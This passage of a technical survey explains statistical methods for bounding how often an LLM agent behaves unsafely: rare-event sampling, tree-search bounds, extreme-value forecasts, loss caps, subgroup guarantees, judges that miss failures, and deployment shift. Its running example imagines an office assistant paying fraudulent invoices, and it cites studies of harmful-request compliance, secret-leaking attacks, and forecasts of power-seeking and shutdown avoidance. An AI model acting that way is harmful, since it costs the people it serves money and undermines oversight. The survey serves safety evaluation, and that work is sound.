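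The tests covered more than 300 events whose probabilities could be established independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the simplest events, the appearance of particular tokens in the text, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to confirm that an agent meets a probability limit when it is only just below that limit.

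Liu, Didier and colleagues use a weighted-ensemble method that samples only from the real, unaltered model. The method starts many outputs and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups similar partial outputs, copies some from groups with few members, and drops some from crowded groups. Each copy carries a share of its group's probability, so the final estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, though the choice affects its precision. On one story prompt with a toxicity rate of about 10⁻⁵, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling.

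In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt techniques from statistical physics, repeatedly modifying outputs and favouring those with extreme scores. They report using eight million generations to study outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion, an estimate too small for direct sampling to check. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events with known probabilities, it found no instances of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

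### Adding up harmful continuations

All these estimates can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also describes a search whose estimate of the probability of harm can only be too low. A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. If the judge classifies a partial answer as harmful, every continuation of it also counts as harmful. The search then adds the probability of that partial answer to a running total and moves on to other parts of the tree.

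Suppose the office assistant begins to pay a false invoice after three choices with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. The probability of this branch is their product, 10⁻⁴. If the search finds another harmful branch with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the assistant's unsafe rate on this email is at least 1.03 × 10⁻⁴. This bound needs no confidence level because the calculation involves no sampling. It holds as long as the search doesn't count a branch twice and the judge is right about the branches it labels harmful.

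Even a good search can explore only a tiny part of the tree. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* chooses which partial answers to explore by combining each one's probability with a measure of how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful answers. If this guides the search poorly, the bound is lower but still valid, because its validity depends only on the token probabilities. The method needs access to the model's internals only to search efficiently.

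The table compares the search with direct sampling on four harmful requests. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total. The model sampled at temperature 1 from its 20 most likely tokens, so the bounds apply to that setting. The upper limits come from two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals.

| Model and subject | Lower bound from the search | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28.4% |
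| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, network intrusion | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbery | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.9% |

The upper limits are loose because 1,000 tokens amount to only about 11 to 69 complete answers. None of these answers was harmful. The two columns differ by at least five orders of magnitude, and the true rate could be anywhere between them. More direct sampling would lower the upper limit, but more searching would not, because it can only raise the lower bound.

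The search can therefore refute a safety claim but never certify one. A lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷ disproves a claim that the model gives a harmful answer to that request at most once in a billion times. It is compatible with a claim of at most one in 10,000, as are all the other bounds in the paper, the largest of which is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Refuting a claim about a whole inbox also requires multiplying the bound by the share of emails with that exact text.

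Adding up the probabilities of safe answers would, in principle, also give an upper limit. But a long answer can be worded in so many ways that even the most common wordings usually account for very little of the total probability.

The search is more useful for finding failures. In one test, it found a meaningless token that was always among the model's ten most likely tokens but had a low probability. When this token was sampled, it led to a harmful answer. Direct sampling would have been very unlikely to reveal this failure. Developers can use such examples to retrain the model.

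### Forecasting from the worst prompts

An office that tests its assistant on 1,000 emails may later receive 100,000, and one of these may be far more dangerous than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how dangerous the most dangerous email will be. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, and examines how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

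Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form called Gumbel, for which the share of prompts scoring above ψ satisfies

ln(share) ≈ aψ + b

when ψ is high. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed,

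ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

which they convert back into a probability.

The line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one office email in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast value of −ln p is then 6.1 for one email in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and 4.1 for one in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. So even if the assistant probably never failed in the test, the results can lead to a forecast of an email that fools it about once in 60 attempts.

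Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 computer-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

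Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. Developers want to know the chance of any harmful answer, which is harder to measure. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, and checked them for keywords. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

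Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. That prediction can fail because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and the method has a similar risk. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the assistant every time. A test of 1,000 emails has a 90% chance of containing no such email, and the developers might then forecast that the worst email among 100,000 would fool the assistant 1.7% of the time. The true figure is almost certainly 100%, because a set that large is almost certain to include the trick.

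The forecast is therefore an extrapolation, not a distribution-free bound. Its accuracy depends on the tail continuing in a straight line beyond the data, and it has no ε or δ. A binomial certificate based on 1,000 clean emails would support a much weaker claim, that the average unsafe rate is at most 0.3%, but that claim would hold at 95% confidence whether or not such a trick existed.

### Later work on forecasts

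*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecasts are more often too high than too low. They estimate the level that one prompt in n exceeds, and fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to overestimate that level. For most practical sample sizes, this overestimate more than offsets an error in the other direction. Even a perfect forecast of the level would be lower than the worst of n prompts about 63% of the time, because the chance that none of the n exceeds it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%.

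That safety margin disappears when the test misses a rare type of dangerous prompt, as in the email trick. The forecast also goes wrong if the tail isn't straight. A normal distribution's tail, for instance, curves downward, even though its maximum eventually follows the Gumbel form. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores on a million real conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly between scores and with sample size.

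They propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They tested this on a small model told to keep a password secret, with a rare set of attacks that the test prompts usually missed. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. The attacks were artificial, and developers would need examples of rare failures to train on, so it is unclear how well the method works for failures nobody has anticipated.

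Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed harmful sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. Their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests closely predicted the worst case among the other 70%. However, they seem to have split the individual rewordings at random. Nearly every original request would then have had rewordings in both parts, and the test would show little about new requests.

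Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests. They blend it with a version that no longer refuses such requests, and measure the compliance rate at different blend strengths. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly linearly as the blend approaches the original model, so they extrapolate to the original. This avoids the unstable weights of importance sampling, but the trend may not stay linear over the extrapolated range.

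The 30-fold saving in the title refers to ranking prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that never got the model to comply in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method picked out the ones that did at least once in 100,000. A method could do this well even if all its estimated rates were ten times too low, so the result doesn't show that the rates are accurate enough for a safety claim.

### Counting responses before the first failure

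Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, there is about a 90% chance that the first 105 are all safe. For each new prompt, their method predicts a lower bound on the number of responses before the first unsafe one. The bound should hold for at least 90% of prompts, or whatever share 1 − α the developers choose.

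To check a prediction directly, the developers would have to keep sampling until a response was unsafe, which might take a million samples. If they stop after C safe responses, they know only that the first failure comes later. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical trials also produce censored observations when patients are still alive at the end of the study, and Davidov and colleagues adapt conformal methods designed for those trials.

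The method first trains a model to predict, for each prompt, the number of responses by which a given share τ of first failures has occurred. A higher τ gives a larger number and a less cautious bound. The method then uses calibration prompts to estimate the share of prompts that fail earlier than predicted, and picks the highest τ that keeps this estimated share within α.

Testing whether the bound holds for a prompt requires sampling at least as many responses as predicted. If the prediction is 500 responses, stopping after 300 safe ones does not show whether the bound holds, and continuing to 1,000 uses more samples than needed. Davidov and colleagues therefore sample each calibration prompt either up to the predicted number of responses, fᵢ, or not at all. They include prompt i with probability πᵢ and weight it by 1/πᵢ to compensate for similar prompts they left out.

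Large weights make the result unstable, so they choose the probabilities that minimise the average weight without exceeding the budget B:

minimise the average of 1/πᵢ
subject to Σ πᵢfᵢ ≤ B.

The solution makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√fᵢ, except where that would push a probability above 1. A prompt that needs 10,000 responses is then a tenth as likely to be included as one that needs 100. It would be a hundredth as likely if every prompt had the same expected share of the budget. The method also caps the length at M, which keeps every weight below γ = max(nM/B, 1) for n calibration prompts.

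With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, the bound holds for a share of new prompts of at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ)/n).

The last term, the slack, can be large. With about 20,000 calibration prompts, 95% confidence and γ = 1, the slack is 3.2 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees about 87%. If the cap is ten times the average budget per prompt, γ is 10 and the guarantee falls to about 72%. Reducing the slack to 0.1 percentage points would take about 21 million prompts even with γ = 1. The method is therefore better suited to setting usage limits than to certifying very rare failures.

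Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B complete 99,442 sentence openings and using a classifier to judge whether the completions were toxic. The method's bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget, much closer to 90% than the theorem guarantees. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious, and a simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The experiment used about 30 million responses, but nearly 25 million of them went into training the prediction model, which happens before the stage that the method makes more efficient.

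The guarantee doesn't require access to the model's internals or an accurate prediction model. Successive responses to a prompt can also depend on each other, as when an attacker learns from each refusal, provided the prompts themselves are i.i.d. However, the 90% is an average over all prompts, so if the developers select the prompts with the highest predicted numbers, the bounds may fail for more than 10% of them.

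### Agents that take many steps

None of these studies tested its method on an agent that uses tools to work through a task. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. Yang and colleagues begin their paper with the dangers of autonomous agents but tested text-generation events. Jones and colleagues came closest by forecasting choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but the models made those choices in multiple-choice questions and did not act on them.

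Importance sampling extends to agents in theory. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations in which the user's replies drop out of the weights, because the simulated user responds in the same way to both models. Tool outputs drop out for the same reason. However, the weights vary too much in long episodes. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the relative variance of the weights is about 0.65 for an answer of 200 tokens, 150 for 2,000 tokens and 5 × 10²¹ for an episode of 20,000 tokens. Altering the assistant for only a few steps would keep the weights manageable, but the developers would have to guess which steps matter.

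Tree search suits agents in one respect, because an episode with an unsafe payment remains unsafe whatever follows. But it also needs the probability of every tool response, which is easy to get only if the sandbox is deterministic. The weighted-ensemble method doesn't need those probabilities, although developers would have to copy the whole sandbox, including the mailbox and account balance, each time they copied a partial run.

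Forecasts and time-to-unsafe-sampling would need the fewest changes because they can treat a complete episode as a single response, but they would require much more computation. Matching even the 25 million training responses with office-assistant episodes would take more than 8,000 times as many episodes as the assistant's original test, which used 3,000.

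## What a low average unsafe rate leaves out

Suppose the office assistant's deployment matches its test exactly, and its unsafe rate is at most 0.1%, as certified. The office still doesn't know how much money an unsafe payment will lose, whether the unsafe payments fall mostly on a few suppliers, or how many unsafe payments the judge missed during the test.

### Losses that the sample misses

If the assistant's only fault is that it sends $1,000,000 to a fraudster in one episode out of 100,000, its average loss is $10 per episode. A test of 3,000 episodes has a 97% chance of containing no such payment, in which case the developers would record an average loss and a standard error of zero.

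A better analysis of the 3,000 losses can't fix this. In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved that without further assumptions, a finite sample can't support a useful confidence interval for an average. When losses have no maximum, a method whose upper limit on the average loss is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible distribution must give an infinite limit in at least 95% of tests, even for a harmless agent.

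The proof, as Angelopoulos and colleagues present it, adds a rare, enormous loss to an ordinary distribution:

1. Take any agent and any amount y above its average loss, such as $1 billion.
2. Invent a second agent that behaves identically, except that with a tiny probability q it causes a loss large enough to raise its average to y.
3. The method must give the second agent a limit of at least y in 95% of tests.
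4. With probability at least 1 − nq, a test of n episodes contains no enormous loss, so the two agents produce the same data. The first agent must therefore also get a limit of at least y in almost 95% of tests.
5. Making the loss larger allows q to be as small as we like, so "almost" disappears. Because y was arbitrary, the limit must be infinite.

Letting the results determine when to stop testing doesn't help, because the theorem also covers sequential tests, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

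Assuming that the losses have a finite variance doesn't help either. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, measure the difficulty with an "effective sample size", which is small when rare, large values account for most of the variance. By their formula, 3,000 episodes of the million-dollar example have an effective sample size of 0.03. The effective size stays below three until the test reaches about 300,000 episodes, when it jumps to the full number. Certifying a rate of one in 100,000 also takes about 300,000 clean episodes. They prove that valid intervals of finite length exist if the developers assume a minimum effective size, but that the developers can't determine from the data which minimum to assume.

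### Capping the loss

If no episode can lose more than a known amount B, the average loss is at most B times the probability of any loss, and the binomial formula gives an upper limit on that probability. If B is $1,000,000, then 3,000 loss-free episodes limit the average loss to $998 per episode. If small losses are common, the developers can choose a threshold t in advance and use t + B × Pr(loss > t) as the limit.

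Lowering the cap is often much easier than testing for longer. To lower the limit to $10, the developers could run about 300,000 episodes without a loss, or they could have the bank refuse to pay out more than $10,000 per episode. The cap has to apply to the episode's total payments, because an assistant that can't make one large payment may make many small ones.

The maximum loss used in the bound also has to be a real limit on losses. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, suggest clipping a robot's cost function at a chosen maximum when no natural one exists. This gives a valid bound on the clipped cost. But if the developers record every loss above $10,000 as $10,000, the bound no longer describes the office's actual losses. Some harms, such as leaking the company's customer records, have no obvious maximum.

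### Quantiles and the worst cases

A quantile needs no cap. The 99.9% quantile of the loss, also called the value at risk, is the amount that at least 99.9% of episodes don't exceed. Vincent and colleagues bound it with one of the sorted losses from the test. If τ is the quantile and k is the smallest whole number for which

Σ C(n, j) τ^j (1 − τ)^(n−j) ≥ 1 − δ, summing over j from 0 to k − 1,

then the k-th smallest loss is a valid upper limit with confidence 1 − δ. Some k satisfies this only if n is at least ln δ / ln τ. For the 99.9% quantile at 95% confidence, this comes to 2,995 episodes, and the limit is the largest loss among them. This is the clean-record test again, with a loss above the limit in place of an unsafe episode.

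But a quantile doesn't measure how much is lost in the episodes beyond it. In the million-dollar example, the 99.9% quantile is zero, and it would still be zero if the fraudster took $1 billion.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst cases, here the worst 0.1% of episodes. In the example, one in 100 of these episodes loses $1,000,000 and the rest lose nothing, so the CVaR is $10,000. Because CVaR is an average, it has no distribution-free limit without a cap on losses or some other assumption about the tail. With a cap of B, a simple limit is the smaller of B and B × Pr(any loss)/0.001. The table shows 95% limits for the example with a cap of $1,000,000.

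| Measure | True value | Limit after 3,000 loss-free episodes | Limit after 30,000 | Limit without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $10 | $998 | $100 | None |
| 99.9% quantile | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | $10,000 | $998,000 | $99,900 | None |

After 3,000 episodes, the CVaR limit is almost the same as the cap, so the test provides almost no information about how bad the worst cases are.

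Vincent and colleagues give general formulas for the average and the CVaR that use the size of every observed loss. Both formulas allow for the same sampling error, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), in every part of the distribution, which makes them loose for rare losses. For 3,000 loss-free episodes, their limit on the average is about $22,300, compared with $998 for the simple limit. Their CVaR limit for the worst 0.1% needs at least 1.5 million episodes, and with that many it only equals the cap. Lowering it to a tenth of the cap would take about 150 million loss-free episodes, compared with 29,956 for the simple limit. The general formulas are better suited to quantities that vary in every episode, such as the time or energy a robot uses.

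### Tail-risk control for language models

Conformal risk control limits an average loss. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. The goal is to limit how harmful people would find a model's worst answers, even though only an automatic score is available when the model is in use.

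For each calibration prompt, the model writes several answers, and people rate how harmful each one is. The method keeps the answers whose automatic score is below a given threshold, and the loss is the worst human rating among them. Raising the threshold never lowers this loss. The developers calculate an upper confidence limit on the CVaR at each threshold, then choose the highest threshold where that limit and the limits at all lower thresholds meet the target. In use, the model keeps generating answers until one scores below the chosen threshold. The guarantee holds even if the automatic score disagrees badly with the human ratings, but the model then has to generate more answers.

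Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing. A toxicity classifier replaced human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it produced the automatic scores. The method met its targets for the CVaR of the worst half, quarter and tenth of prompts.

The paper gives three ways to calculate the confidence limit. The recommended one needed the fewest extra answers, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many prompts, although the introduction describes the guarantees as finite-sample. The other two are valid for any sample size but stricter. With 6,000 calibration prompts, one of them assigns the maximum rating to the top 1.75% of the distribution. This is tolerable for the worst 10%, but it would give no information about the worst 0.1%. The experiment therefore shows control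 of moderately bad outcomes, but an agent's most serious failures are usually much rarer.

To use the method, the office assistant would have to draft several payment plans and carry out one with an acceptable score, because it can't make a payment and then try again.

### Small groups with high rates

An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose 1% of the office's invoices come from foreign suppliers, and the assistant makes an unsafe payment on 10% of those and on none of the others. Its overall unsafe rate is 0.1%. In general, if the overall rate is at most ε, the rate in a group that makes up a share s of episodes can be as high as ε/s.

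Conformal guarantees can also hold on average while failing for a particular group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but might be wrong for every patient under 25.

The developers can address this by testing each group separately. To certify an unsafe rate below 0.1% for foreign invoices at 95% confidence, they need 2,995 clean episodes with foreign invoices. If they draw invoices at random from all the office's mail, they need to run about 300,000 episodes to get that many. Drawing only from the foreign invoices avoids the extra runs, provided the archive records where each invoice came from.

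Certifying ten groups so that all ten limits hold together with 95% confidence takes 5,296 clean episodes per group, or about 53,000 in total. A similar calculation applies to averages of capped losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with n data points, the typical width of the confidence intervals for K groups is proportional to √(K/n), so keeping the same precision with ten times as many groups takes ten times as much data.

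Groups can overlap, since an invoice may be both foreign and from a new supplier. For conformal prediction, Barber and colleagues calibrate a threshold for each sufficiently large group and apply the most cautious threshold among the groups a case belongs to. This works well if the collection of groups has a low VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, relative to the amount of data. The groups also have to be defined by facts known before the outcome, so there can't be a group for emails that use a trick nobody has thought of.

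### Guarantees for every group or every input

It would be better to protect every group above a certain size, named or not, and a strict enough overall limit does this. If the overall unsafe rate is at most sε, no group with a share of at least s can have a rate above ε. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of episodes, the developers need an overall limit of one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean episodes.

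Ruling out an unsafe rate of 0.2% in every group that makes up 1% of an assistant's emails takes at least as many samples as ruling out an overall rate of 0.002%. Suppose the assistant always fails on a particular 0.002% of emails and never on any others. Some group making up 1% of the mail contains all of those emails and has an unsafe rate of 0.2%, so a test that rules out every such group must also rule out this overall rate. Barber and colleagues prove a corresponding result for prediction intervals. If a method limits errors to 5% in every group making up at least a tenth of the population, its intervals can be essentially no shorter on average than those of a method that limits overall errors to 0.5%.

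A useful guarantee becomes impossible as the groups shrink to single inputs. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that applies when inputs never repeat exactly. Under that theorem, a distribution-free method that is right at least 95% of the time for every individual input must have prediction intervals of infinite average length.

Suppose a guard must keep the chance of letting an unsafe payment through to at most 5% for each individual email. The test almost certainly didn't include the next email, so its results are compatible with an assistant that always fails on that email. In that case, the guard would have to block the payment at least 95% of the time. Because it can't distinguish that case from a harmless one, it has to block nearly every payment, however few failures the test found.

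To estimate the risk from an individual email, people often assume that similar emails lead to similar behaviour. The assumption is often reasonable, but a distribution-free method can't rely on it, and attackers look for emails that violate it. With a certificate of 0.1%, the chance of an unsafe payment may therefore be zero for most emails and 100% for a few, rather than 0.1% for each.

### When the judge misses unsafe episodes

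All these calculations take the judge's labels as correct. Suppose the judge misses a share m of unsafe episodes. If the true unsafe rate is p, the judge correctly flags a share (1 − m)p of all episodes, so the total share it flags is at least that large. A limit u on the flagged rate therefore gives

p ≤ u/(1 − m).

With 3,000 episodes and no flags, u is 0.1%. If the judge misses a fifth of unsafe episodes, the limit on the true rate rises to 0.125%, and if it misses nine-tenths, the limit rises to 1%. Mouzouni measured miss rates of 38% to 94% for one judge, which would multiply a limit by between 1.6 and 17. That judge assessed short answers to questions, so the miss rate of a judge that has to find one bad payment in a 200-step transcript needs to be measured separately.

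False alarms cause a different problem. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the exact relation

flagged rate = f + (1 − m − f)p,

where f is the share of safe episodes that the judge wrongly flags. If f is 1%, a perfectly safe assistant gets about 30 flags in 3,000 episodes. The simple limit is then about 1.35%, even if the judge never misses anything.

The method subtracts the expected false alarms, using a small set of human labels to estimate f and m. This works when failures are common. The main illustration tests whether a model's failure rate is below 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Even there, the test is noticeably weaker than it would be with exact values of f and m.

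When failures are rare, the estimate of the false alarm rate f is too uncertain. With 1,000 safe episodes labelled by people and f near 1%, its standard error is 0.31 percentage points, about three times the 0.1% limit the office wants to certify. It is simpler to have people check every flagged episode, since reading thirty transcripts doesn't take long. This removes the false alarms, so the only errors left are the unsafe episodes that were never flagged.

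### Why the miss rate is hard to measure

Measuring m requires known unsafe episodes, and a safe agent produces very few. Even if the judge catches all ten out of ten, the 95% upper limit on m is 26%. Lowering the limit to 5% requires 59 unsafe episodes with no misses.

If the assistant's true unsafe rate is 0.02%, people would have to read about 295,000 transcripts to find 59 unsafe ones. Yet they could usually certify the 0.1% limit by reading only 7,752 transcripts, without the judge's help. Reading only the flagged transcripts would never reveal the failures the judge missed. People can check for those by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but they need about 3,000 with no failures to show that missed failures make up at most 0.1% of unflagged episodes.

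A judge therefore saves work only if the unsafe examples come from another source, such as a red team or an altered version of the assistant. Suppose the developers collect 59 examples this way and the judge catches them all. If they split the 5% risk of error equally between the two limits, 3,000 episodes without flags support a combined limit of 0.13%. This assumes the judge is at least as good at catching the assistant's natural failures as the collected ones. Red-team examples may be more obvious, and a new version of the assistant may fail in ways that are harder to detect.

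The formula of Feng, Shen and colleagues doesn't solve this. It adjusts for uncertainty about m through the term

ε² m(1 − m)/n₁,

where ε is the limit being tested, m is the estimated miss rate and n₁ is the number of human-labelled unsafe examples. If the judge catches every example, the estimated m is zero and so is the adjustment, even if there were only ten examples. The exact binomial limit of 26% is a better guide.

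Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make such estimates more stable by restricting the judge's error rates to ranges suggested by the human labels. Their method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and a version that groups cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. They accept some bias in return, so the result is an estimate, not a certificate. If none of the human-labeled examples are unsafe, the range for the miss rate comes entirely from the method's starting assumption.

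### Bounds on the judge's overall error

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) certifies the judge itself. The judge can search the web when it is unsure about an answer, and abstain if it is still unsure afterwards. With a chosen confidence, its error rate among the verdicts it gives is at most α.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the error of judges that classify a model's responses as safe or unsafe. They start with an existing safety classifier and train a very small adjustment to it. The fewer bits needed to describe the adjustment, the less it can have memorised the training data, and the tighter the bound. The same labelled examples can therefore be used for both training and certification. One technique, which shares a single scaling number across the whole network, shortens the description from 576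 bits to 80 in their example. It gave the tightest bounds in all 40 comparisons, across five classifiers and four benchmarks.

Both guarantees concern the overall error rate, which is a poor guide to m when unsafe episodes are rare. If one episode in 1,000 is unsafe, a judge that labels every episode safe is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but it misses every unsafe episode.

A limit e on the overall error is still usable if it covers the same distribution of episodes. Every unsafe episode is either flagged or counted among the judge's errors, so

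p ≤ u + e.

This avoids having to estimate m, but e has to be about as small as the limit the developers want to certify. With u = 0.1% and e = 5%, the limit on the unsafe rate is 5.1%. Under Lamb and colleagues' formula, even a judge with an 80-bit adjustment and no errors on its training data would need about 72,000 labelled examples to get e down to 0.1%. The judge would need only 2,995 correct verdicts if it were tested on examples not used in its training. Their method is most useful when labelled data is scarce and an error of a few percent is acceptable, but these conditions seldom hold when certifying that an agent rarely fails.

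## How differences between testing and deployment break the bound

In deployment, the emails, the users and sometimes the model come from a different distribution than in the test, so the true unsafe rate may exceed the certified limit. How far it can rise depends on how the two distributions differ, which the test episodes alone do not reveal.

### Carrying a bound over to deployment

Let P be the distribution of complete episodes in the test and Q the distribution in deployment. The total variation distance t between them, as *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it, is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) for any event A. One such event is that the episode is unsafe. If its probability is at most ε in the test, its probability in deployment is therefore at most

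ε + t.

Another limit uses ratios. Suppose deployment makes no unsafe episode more than C times as likely as the test did, so that q(x) ≤ C p(x) for every unsafe episode x. Adding up over all unsafe episodes gives

Σ q(x) ≤ C Σ p(x) ≤ Cε.

Both limits keep the certificate's confidence of 1 − δ, as long as the developers have the right value for t or C.

In the earlier example, the assistant makes an unsafe payment on 10% of foreign invoices, which are 1% of the mail, and on no other mail. Suppose the certificate's ε equals the true rate of 0.1%. The table shows the effect of each of three changes to the office's mail.

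| Change in deployment | ε + t | Cε | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign invoices rise from 1% to 3% of mail | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% of emails are of a new kind, on which the assistant fails half the time | 0.2% | No limit | 0.15% |
| A fraudulent email that always works rises from one in a million to 1% of mail | 1.1% | No limit | 1.1% |

The ratio works well when a familiar risk becomes more common, but no finite C is large enough if deployment brings unsafe episodes that could not have occurred in the test. In the last row C is 10,000, so Cε is above 100%. Developers can also combine the two limits. If new kinds of episode make up a share w of deployment, and familiar unsafe episodes are at most C times as likely as in the test, the unsafe rate is at most Cε + w.

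C tends to be small only if the agent stays the same. The probability of an episode is the probability of its email multiplied by the probabilities of everything the agent and its tools then do. If only the mix of emails changes, the other factors cancel and C is a ratio of email frequencies. If the model changes, the ratio also includes the probabilities of every token the model writes, and over a long episode it can be as extreme as the weights in importance sampling.

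### Why small shifts ruin rare-event claims

In the table's second row, the new emails add 0.1% × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the unsafe rate. That hardly matters to an office with a certified limit of 1%. But with a limit of 10⁻⁴, the true rate could be six times the limit, and with a limit of 10⁻⁶, about 500 times. Longer testing lowers ε but doesn't change the 5 × 10⁻⁴.

For ε + t to support a claim of about 10⁻⁴, t has to be about 10⁻⁴ or less, and showing this by sampling takes many emails. Suppose one kind of email was absent from the test and makes up 10⁻⁴ of deployment traffic. By the clean-record formula, ruling out such a group at 95% confidence takes 29,956 deployment emails. The developers could instead run the assistant on those emails and certify the deployed rate directly, without using t.

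This example is easy because it assumes that someone would recognise the new kind of email on sight. The difference could also be a slight change in something common, such as the share of invoices that arrive on a Monday. If that share is near a half, measuring it to within 10⁻⁴ takes about 96 million emails.

Without some assumption about how testing and deployment can differ, no practical sample is large enough to estimate the distance t between their distributions. Suppose we split a list of 10²⁰ possible emails in half at random, then draw test emails from one half and deployment emails from the other. The distance t is 1, the largest possible value. But samples of a few million emails will probably contain no repeats, so the two samples look just as they would if both came from the whole list. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating t impractical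 for anyone who doesn't know the probabilities under both distributions.

### The loss of conformal coverage

Conformal thresholds have a similar problem. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure it by swapping cases. Let Z be the n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new case trades places with calibration case i. If the cases are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution. In general, the error rate is at most

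α + Σ d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)) / (n + 1), summing over i from 1 to n,

where R replaces each case with its score and d is the total variation distance. If the cases are independent, each term in the sum is at most 2tᵢ, where tᵢ is the distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case.

For example, suppose the office's mail changes gradually, so that the case k places before the new one is at a distance of at most k × 10⁻⁵ from it. With 1,000 calibration cases, the average distance is at most about 0.5%, and the error rate can rise by about one percentage point. A guard calibrated to block 1% of harmless payments might then block 2%. It might instead block fewer than 1%, because the drift can lower the scores as easily as raise them. Barber and colleagues note that nobody can tell which will happen without further assumptions.

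If all the calibration cases come from one distribution and only the new case differs, the error rate rises by at most t, for the same reason as in the binomial case. The factor of 2 comes from allowing every case to have its own distribution.

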